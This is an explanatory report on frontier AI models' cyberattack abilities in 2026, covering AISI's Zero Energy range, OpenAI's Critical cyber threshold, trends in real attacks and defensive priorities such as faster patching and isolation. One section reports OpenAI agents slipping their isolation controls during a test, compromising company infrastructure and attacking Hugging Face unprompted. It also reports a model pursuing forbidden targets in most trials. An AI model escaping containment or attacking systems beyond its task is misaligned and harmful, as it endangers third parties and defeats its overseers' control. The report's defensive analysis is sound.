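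Earlier AISI ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. The range described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had no planted route, so AISI didn't know in advance whether there was a way through.

Each model started on a separate Linux machine connected to the network, but had no login for the network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows systems. To prove it had succeeded, it had to recover the scrambled version of the main administrator's password that Windows stores, which served the same purpose as the flags in *ExploitGym*.

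| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

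Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model would always succeed. If its true chance were 78% per run, it would still win all 12 about 5% of the time:

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

So the true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they can't be used to estimate what share of other networks the model would defeat.

AISI gave the models the goal but no advice on how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges. A model that only reused known attacks would probably have got stuck on a network with no planted weakness, and this may be why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

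The test doesn't measure how well the models write operating-system exploits. An attacker can take over a network without exploiting a new software flaw, for example by finding an account with more permissions than it needs. Zero Energy is better evidence about moving between machines, which most exploit tests leave out.

### How far the result applies to real networks

The setup error matters most for the question of how an attacker gets in. AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside. A mistake in the range's router settings let them reach protected internal services from the start, though without a login, so the test mostly skipped the first item on the attacker's list. AISI plans to correct this in the next version and to test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

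Detection was also easier to avoid than it should be in a well-run company. The endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated suspicious activity or shut the attacker out. In a typical run, a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. A good team might well have caught it, since models have improved little at evasion, but the fastest run would have left only five hours.

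Some of the defences were missing or out of date. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that use virtual machines to guard passwords and other secrets, because they worked poorly inside the simulation. The systems had only the updates available before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the target was recent but not fully current by the standard used for the rest of the evidence. AISI also turned off the models' own safeguards against misuse.

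Zero Energy also differed from a real company's network in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. But it also had no employees to trick into giving away a password, and none of the forgotten old systems that often give attackers a way in. The NCSC said it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

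Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, concluded that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This second judgement goes beyond the test because it depends on the NCSC's experience of how weak real networks are. It is still reasonable, since a model that can defeat a hardened network should find many ordinary ones easier.

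### How OpenAI defines "Critical" cyber capability

AI companies publish rules for handling models that could cause severe harm, and OpenAI's rules refer directly to exploits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can do either of these:

- find and develop working zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels", in many hardened and important real systems without human help
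- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

OpenAI sets the threshold this high because it is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The boundary between High and Critical is less clear than it looks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that a High model might develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", which is close to the exploit condition for Critical. The main differences are that a Critical model must succeed against many systems and without human help, so a single impressive exploit shouldn't be enough to classify a model as Critical.

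On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold, the first model to do so. Part of its evidence came from two expert-led assessments. In one, the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the other, it found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary account to root.

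OpenAI named neither product, and one browser and one operating system may not count as "many". The 948 Linux exploits came later and are all for one kernel, so they show depth more than breadth. The condition about complete attacks now has better support. Zero Energy gave the models a broad goal and a hardened target, and they devised their own route. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are Critical, although the models' head start meant they didn't carry out every stage of an attack.

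Irregular's assessment fits the rating less well. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports the same limit for GPT-6 Cyber, which solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's test. The specialised model solved 90 of the 288 challenges overall, fewer than GPT-6 Astra's 96.

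Much of the disagreement probably comes from the word "hardened", which has no agreed meaning. A desktop with all its default defences on is hardened compared with most benchmark targets, but experts can lock a system down much further. The Critical rating looks well supported if "hardened" means having the default defences on, but the evidence is still thin if it means locked down by experts.

Default defences do seem to stop the newest models less often than they stopped earlier ones. Atom Heart Magazine gives scores for the standard version of *ExploitGym* and for a hardened version:

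| Model | Standard | Hardened | Hardened as a share of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.43% | 29.69% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.45% | 36.94% | 76% |

In the original test, Mythos Preview could repeat only 29% of its successes with defences on, and GPT-5.5 18%. The hardened version may not use the same tasks or defences as that rerun, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a rise from under a third to about three quarters in a few months is large.

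### What the rating changes

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. In practice, OpenAI paused the internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the release. On 1 September, it decided that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It released the model but at first restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

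On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that it had mostly drawn up in 2023. OpenAI has a good deal of discretion because it sets the thresholds, judges whether a model meets them and decides which safeguards are enough. AISI's test is useful partly because a government body ran it, though OpenAI had already rated both models Critical by the time AISI published.

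CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical in November, while the older GPT-5.6 Cyber had been rated High.

Other companies use different criteria. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its cyber threshold on harm. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected damage. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, but it listed advanced cyber operations, including discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, as an ability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards.

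The same laboratory result can therefore have different consequences. A model that writes zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without help meets OpenAI's threshold by definition. Google's wording also requires an estimate of how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, which is closer to the real concern but much harder to measure. Anthropic had no formal threshold and left more to judgement, but it still limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

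### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a known Linux kernel flaw on the company's own systems during an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it.

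The agents moved from one technology company's working systems to another's. These were not simulations, so the incident is stronger evidence than Zero Energy that agents can get through real networks. It is weaker evidence about exploits for current systems, because the kernel flaw was already known. The agents also started inside OpenAI's network, whereas an outside attacker would first have had to find a way in.

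OpenAI later tested how often its models would try something similar. It gave them the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks and placed tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Atom Heart Magazine reports that in a related test of GPT-6 Cyber, the rate was 0.07% without explicit safety instructions and zero with them. These tests measure whether a model chooses to attack something off limits, so they aren't evidence that the newer models would be less able to do it if a user wanted them to.

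### AI in attacks by criminals and states

Google reported in May 2026 that criminals had a zero-day exploit that someone had probably built with AI. Investigators usually can't be more certain than that, because an exploit does the same thing whoever wrote it, and they have to infer its origin from clues such as the style of the code. A single case shows that criminals can get this kind of help from a model, but not how often they do or whether the model did most of the work on the exploit.

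Google also described state-backed groups asking AI models about router firmware. The questions show what interested the groups, but a company that runs a model can't see what a user later does with the answers. Kaiser's research on home routers suggests that the questions are worth taking seriously, since a state can easily afford the equipment Kaiser used.

AI can also help attackers indirectly, by revealing flaws that anyone can then exploit. Researchers found Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, with the help of an AI system. Once such a flaw is public, an attacker doesn't need AI to exploit it on unpatched machines. Such attacks would result from AI discovery, but they wouldn't be evidence that the attackers had used a model themselves.

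In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. That is consistent with the cases above, since criminals and spies wanted zero-days and access to routers long before language models existed.

### Whether attacks are increasing

The security company VulnCheck found that the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% in 2026. One might expect that share to have risen if AI had already made working exploits easy for criminals to obtain.

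But the number of recorded vulnerabilities has more than doubled since 2025, so attackers who exploit the same share of them are exploiting more flaws. Suppose researchers record 50,000 vulnerabilities in one year and 100,000 in the next. If attackers exploit 1.4% each year, the number of exploited flaws rises from 700 to 1,400, and a company that runs the affected software has twice as many to deal with.

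The steady share is also a little surprising. If AI tools were mostly finding minor flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share should have fallen as the total grew. It didn't, which suggests that attackers have kept pace with discovery, whether or not they used AI to do so. The figure covers all kinds of software, so it can't show what is happening to operating systems or firmware in particular. It also misses attacks that nobody has noticed, and attackers may start using some of this year's flaws later.

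In July 2026, an FBI official said the bureau had not seen attackers use these capabilities on a large scale. At that point, GPT-6 Astra was unavailable and only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview. The remark is good evidence about the first half of the year, but it is now out of date.

More recent figures from the UK are less reassuring. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may come from victims and investigators becoming quicker to suspect AI, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a jump to more than six times the previous monthly average. "AI-assisted" can also cover anything from a well-written phishing email to a new exploit.

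One of the recent attacks hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and some of its services were still offline a week later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. That description doesn't establish what the AI did or whether the attackers used an exploit.

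## What the evidence implies for defensive priorities

On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. The agents run on toolkits such as ARTEX, which automate parts of an attack. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said these toolkits let attackers work faster and target more organisations, but don't change their methods or the vulnerabilities they exploit.

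If so, familiar defences still work, and organisations mainly have to decide which to strengthen first. The evidence on exploits supports five priorities, though it supports some much better than others.

### Install fixes faster

Because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, every machine whose owner hasn't installed it becomes easier to attack.

Mythos Preview wrote root exploits for old Linux flaws on its own, given only a CVE number and a reference to the fix. Carlini and colleagues report that one exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, and a harder one took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each.

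This evidence is strong for Linux and other open-source software, but weaker for closed systems. Still, Calif's two Screen Sharing exploits, which took about four hours in total, show that compiled updates can also reveal flaws.

Large organisations can get much faster at fixing known weaknesses. The UK government has cut the time it takes from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If an attacker needs one day to write an exploit, systems are then exposed to it for seven days instead of 49.

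The main drawback is disruption. An update can break something that used to work, so careful organisations test it first, and many updates need a restart that takes a service offline. Some newer updates, called "hotpatch" updates, avoid the restart. NHS England Digital notes that Microsoft turned these on by default in May 2026 for eligible Windows devices that organisations manage through its Intune service. Carlini and colleagues also want software distributors to release more security fixes as soon as they are ready, which distributors now usually do only for flaws that attackers are already using.

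Fast updates don't stop zero-days. Before fixes existed, attackers exploited three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which gives staff remote access to their employer's network. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix one of these flaws and told them to look for signs of a break-in. The attack could evade Ivanti's checking tool, so an organisation that installed the fix and got a clean result might still have had an intruder.

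### Treat an ordinary account as root

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI advises that an ordinary account on a system without the latest updates "should be considered functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. For Linux, this is the best supported of the five priorities. OpenAI's 948 root exploits worked on the latest kernel, so the advice may understate the risk.

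The evidence for Windows and macOS consists of a few exploits, most of them written by experts with AI help. Planning on the same assumption for those systems is still sensible, because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

Least privilege, the standard advice to give each account only the access it needs, offers less protection if attackers can take over the kernel. The kernel enforces those limits, so an attacker who controls it can ignore them. Least privilege still limits which other machines an account can log in to. But if one machine holds both a public web service and the payroll records, even careful permissions may not keep the two apart, so the records should be on another machine.

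The same problem affects containers, which many cloud services use to keep customers' programs separate. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a kernel exploit in one can expose all the others. OpenAI recommends stronger barriers such as Firecracker and gVisor. Firecracker puts each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. gVisor handles most of a program's requests itself, so the program has little direct contact with the real kernel.

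Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that researchers found with an AI system, shows the benefit of isolating customers from one another. The security company Bugcrowd reports that the flaw gave ordinary users root access on several major Linux distributions but did not affect Firecracker or gVisor. Bugcrowd put systems that run several customers' code on a shared kernel in its most urgent category. Owners who gave each customer a separate machine could keep to their usual update schedule.

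These barriers can have flaws too. The virtual-machine flaw that Mythos Preview found was in a program written in a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent memory errors. Such a program still needs some unprotected code to control the hardware, and the flaw was in that code. The flaw let a program inside the virtual machine write to memory outside it. Mythos Preview couldn't exploit the flaw, but a newer model might.

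Strong isolation uses extra memory or processing time, and some software won't run under it. These drawbacks are easiest to justify for untrusted code, such as customers' programs or anything an AI agent has downloaded.

### Prefer barriers to tedious obstacles

Some defences block an attack outright, while others make it so tedious that most attackers give up. A machine that keeps trying can get past the second kind, but not the first. If a hotel hides its master key among 10,000 others, a burglar with ten minutes won't find it, but a machine that tries one key a second will find it in less than three hours.

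Anthropic argues that AI most weakens defences that work by making attacks tedious, because an agent can get through the tedious steps quickly and cheaply. Carlini and colleagues describe exploit writing as a mostly mechanical process of chaining together well-understood primitives. If they are right, much of the protection that defenders got from the difficulty of writing exploits depended on human attackers running out of patience.

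The measured effect of defences partly fits this argument. Standard defences stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in *ExploitGym*, but the newest models keep most of their score on a hardened version, and the hardened kernelCTF kernel raised OpenAI's cost per exploit only modestly. Neither test separated defences that make exploitation tedious from those that block it outright, so the results can't show that the second kind is more effective.

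It is also hard to say in advance which defences will stop an attack and which will only hinder it. Hardened usercopy, a Linux kernel defence, worked as designed and kept Mythos Preview from reading the parts of memory that would have been most useful to it. The model pieced together what it needed from the parts the defence still allowed it to read, and gained root access in under a day.

The clearest defence is to remove whatever the attacker needs to reach. For example, Calif's Screen Sharing exploits can't work on a Mac with Screen Sharing turned off. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, calls this approach "defensive minimalism". He thinks defenders should have to justify keeping every open port, plugin, feature and long-lived password, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

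Roth's reason is that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. A small company with an odd, forgotten web application was fairly safe because no expert would spend a week on it. An agent can examine that application for a few dollars, so obscurity no longer protects the company much.

Removing features gives limited protection. kernelCTF's kernel had fewer features to attack, and OpenAI's agents still found 21 ways to get root. Removing a feature also takes it away from anyone who may be using it.

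Software makers can go further and prevent whole classes of flaw. The UK's NCSC wants them to use memory-safe languages and technologies such as CHERI, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. CHERI is a processor design in which each pointer carries hardware-enforced limits on the memory it can reach. Rewriting old software can take years, and CHERI needs new processors. Neither would stop logic flaws such as those in Screen Sharing.

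### Use test exploits to decide what to fix first

A working exploit is the best evidence that a flaw is dangerous. Jay Gazlay, who leads CISA's vulnerability management, said in October that ordering a fix requires proof of what the flaw can do. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, his team used a frontier model to turn what had looked like a minor crash into remote code execution. A team that trusted the original rating would have given that flaw low priority.

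In October, OpenAI spent about $450 per reproduced flaw on writing test exploits, but only about $70 on reproducing and patching it. If a fix is simple and safe, applying it makes more sense than spending six times as much to learn how urgent it is. A test exploit is worth the money when the fix would interrupt an important service, or when staff have more reports than they can handle.

A working exploit is a good reason to give a flaw higher priority, but failed attempts to write one shouldn't lower its priority much, because even several failures leave considerable doubt about whether the flaw can be exploited. Whoever writes test exploits must also store them securely, because a thief could use them immediately.

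Gazlay also said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws supports this, but that figure partly reflects a time when few people could write exploits. As exploits become easier to write, attackers may start using flaws that previously weren't worth the effort.

### Replace or isolate devices that won't get a fix

Some devices with Broadcom's flawed WiFi software will never get a fix, so faster updates can't protect them. The case for replacing them depends very little on how good AI becomes, because the flaw is public and permanent. AI makes replacement more urgent by reducing the skill and time needed to attack an unfamiliar device.

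In December the NCSC advised taking old systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This can be expensive when the old computer controls a hospital scanner or a factory machine that would otherwise last another decade. The owner can instead put the computer on a separate network that carries only the traffic it needs. A separate network won't protect a home router from Kaiser's attack, which arrives by radio, so this kind of router needs replacing.

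Owners first have to know which devices are affected, and this is harder when a flaw has no CVE number. Gazlay recommends that agencies keep an inventory of their equipment and ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in each product. With that list, an owner who read about the Broadcom flaw could check which devices contained the faulty software.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that companies prepare for reports of critical flaws in products they no longer support, made by developers they bought. Deciding who would repair such a product is much easier before a report arrives.

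### Why fixes fall behind

Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, The Hacker News reports. A security team can become more productive and still fall behind when the number of disclosures doubles.

Suppose a team receives 50 valid reports a month and fixes all 50. AI tools then double the reports to 100, and AI-drafted patches help the team fix 60. The backlog grows by

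100 − 60 = 40 flaws a month

and reaches 480 after a year. At 60 fixes a month, a new report that waits its turn will wait

480 ÷ 60 = 8 months

The team is fixing more flaws than ever, but a serious flaw that it once would have fixed almost immediately could now wait eight months. If only ten of the 100 flaws reported each month are dangerous and the team can identify them, it can fix those ten immediately and let the others wait. Ranking flaws correctly therefore becomes more valuable as the backlog grows.

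A rich company can fix a great many flaws in its own code. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security, and it credited language models for the volume. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate updates. But attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix, so a customer who skips that month's updates leaves far more known flaws open than skipping a month did before.

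Open-source projects often rely on a few volunteers. In November, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models had found in open-source software. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Even if all 217 fixes came in the seven months after April, the pace was only 31 a month, and fixing the rest at that pace would take about 13 years.

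The real situation is probably better than that, because many of the reports may be recent and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Still, the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is so large that accounting for these factors is unlikely to close it.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme tries to narrow the gap by sending people along with the reports. By June, Trail of Bits engineers working full-time on 19 open-source projects had found hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted. OpenAI says the engineers checked every finding by hand because frontier models produce many false positives. They also remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and write patches in each project's preferred style, while maintainers decide what to accept.

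AI saved the engineers a lot of time on some tasks. In less than a day, they built an automated testing system that Trail of Bits estimates would normally take at least several weeks. But the company had committed its entire security research organisation to the programme's first stage, and Anthropic's ledger covers 680 projects. There may not be enough experts to give every project that much attention.

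AI-written patches won't remove the need for those experts soon. A patch is harder to verify than an exploit, because it can block one attack but miss a slight variation of it, as some of OpenAI's first Linux patches did. Someone also has to maintain the new code for years.

CISA is also preparing for more vulnerability reports. According to MeriTalk, Gold Eagle, a government platform for handling vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, will use AI to sort reports and is being prepared for hundreds of thousands of cases. Sorting will help only if someone can fix the flaws given highest priority.

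### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though attackers may gain at first. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them to find flaws early.

Developers can search code before they release it, an advantage attackers can't match. OpenAI reports that its researchers found three exploitable flaws in V8 and got them fixed within days of their introduction, so an attacker would have had very little time to use them.

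One fix can also break many attackers' exploits. In May, two days before the Pwn2Own contest, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found. OpenAI says five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a successful Firefox exploit at the event. If skilled people tend to find the same flaws, fixing those flaws disables many of the exploits attackers have. Other people were already reporting some of the Linux flaws that OpenAI found, which also suggests that separate searches tend to find the same flaws.

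The opposing argument is that attackers face fewer restrictions. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal whose agent crashes a target can move on to another, but a hospital whose agent shuts down the wrong server may harm patients. Roth makes a similar point about speed, that an alert can arrive within seconds but deciding to take an important system offline takes an hour.

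The think tank IAPS argues in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that defenders can't keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer barriers to doing so. Paul Chichester of the NCSC is more hopeful. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes him as saying "Attackers aren't omnipotent" and reports that he urged defenders to use the technology to their own advantage.

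The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute. Martin noted in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Since then, CISA has responded to many attacks by AI agents, and reports of AI-assisted attacks in the UK have risen sharply.

Much of the disagreement may come from treating defenders as one group. The makers of Chrome and Firefox can search their own code and send fixes to users automatically, so they have a good chance of staying ahead of attackers. A small firm with a ten-year-old router gets none of that benefit. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's annual review predicts such a divide, in which well-resourced organisations gain most from AI while those with old technology and little money become more attractive targets.

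### The case for early access

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Cheng and colleagues say that the model's ability to build complete exploits was a main reason for restricting its release.

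Attackers and defenders will both eventually have models like this, so defenders should get them first and fix as many flaws as they can. The Firefox case shows that a fix made only two days before an attack can be enough. UK government teams used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems and then fixed them.

One objection is that the head start is short. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, warned that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, and that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would be many months behind (iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). Recognising a published flaw is much easier than discovering or exploiting it, so these reproductions overstate how far open models had caught up. But even the more cautious estimates put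 the lag at only about four to seven months, and after seven months maintainers had fixed few of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger.

Early access also favours organisations that are already strong. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its models and gave $4 million to open-source groups, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The credits can be used to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay volunteers to review those patches. Because fixes lag far behind discoveries, early access would probably have been more useful if a larger share of the funding had gone to maintainers.

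Early access could also produce a stream of fixes that attackers can study to find the underlying flaws. Organisations that lack access to the model and install updates slowly could be worse off for a while. This is a reason to help them update faster, but only a weak reason to leave the flaws unrepaired, since attackers would probably find many of them anyway.

On balance, early access seems better than releasing such a model to everyone at once, but its benefit depends on how many flaws people repair before attackers catch up. In October, Anthropic widened access by introducing three tiers for security professionals who pass its checks, which should help smaller teams that weren't among the original partners.

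### How government guidance compares

CISA and the NCSC both want faster fixes, but they differ in how selective they are. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. The order uses four tests:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether attackers are already known to exploit the flaw
- whether an attacker could automate the exploit
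- how much control a successful attack would give

Federal agencies have three days to patch the most urgent flaws, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. In the Ivanti case, a local privilege escalation flaw had a three-day deadline, while a flaw that let a logged-in attacker upload files remotely had two weeks. The shorter deadline for the local flaw fits the advice to take local exploits seriously, since attackers were using the two flaws together.

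CISA's third and fourth tests roughly cover whether a working exploit exists and what it achieves, so test exploits could help agencies apply them. The second test is more backward-looking, so it will miss a flaw that an AI agent could exploit tomorrow but that nobody has used yet.

In May, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws. It recommended updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that the NCSC advised organisations short of resources to start with internet-facing systems and then work inwards. By December, the NCSC was asking organisations to address vulnerabilities in connected systems "within hours, not days".

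The evidence better supports the NCSC's approach for ordinary laptops and phones, because automatic updates take little effort and a model can build an exploit from a fix in less than a day. CISA's approach suits systems where each update needs testing or downtime. An attacker who needs only one day can still exploit a system that is patched within three, so owners may need to take exposed systems off the internet until they can install the fix.

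Both agencies also recommend reducing what attackers can reach from the internet and limiting how far an intruder can get. CISA advises dividing networks into separate parts, and the NCSC wants organisations to be able to isolate a compromised system while keeping essential services running. OpenAI's warning about ordinary accounts makes this advice more important, because permissions on a single machine may not stop an intruder.

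Much of the guidance, such as using phishing-resistant logins, testing backups and practising responses to attacks, has little to do with new exploits. This is reasonable, since most of the 337 incidents in the NCSC's annual review involved familiar weaknesses, and none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks created a new class of attack. Most of the AI models that reached real systems during safety tests over the summer also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

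Smaller organisations may struggle to follow even this advice. In November, the UK government announced a £2.4 million fund that pays 75% of the cost of a new certificate in basic security for small and medium-sized businesses.
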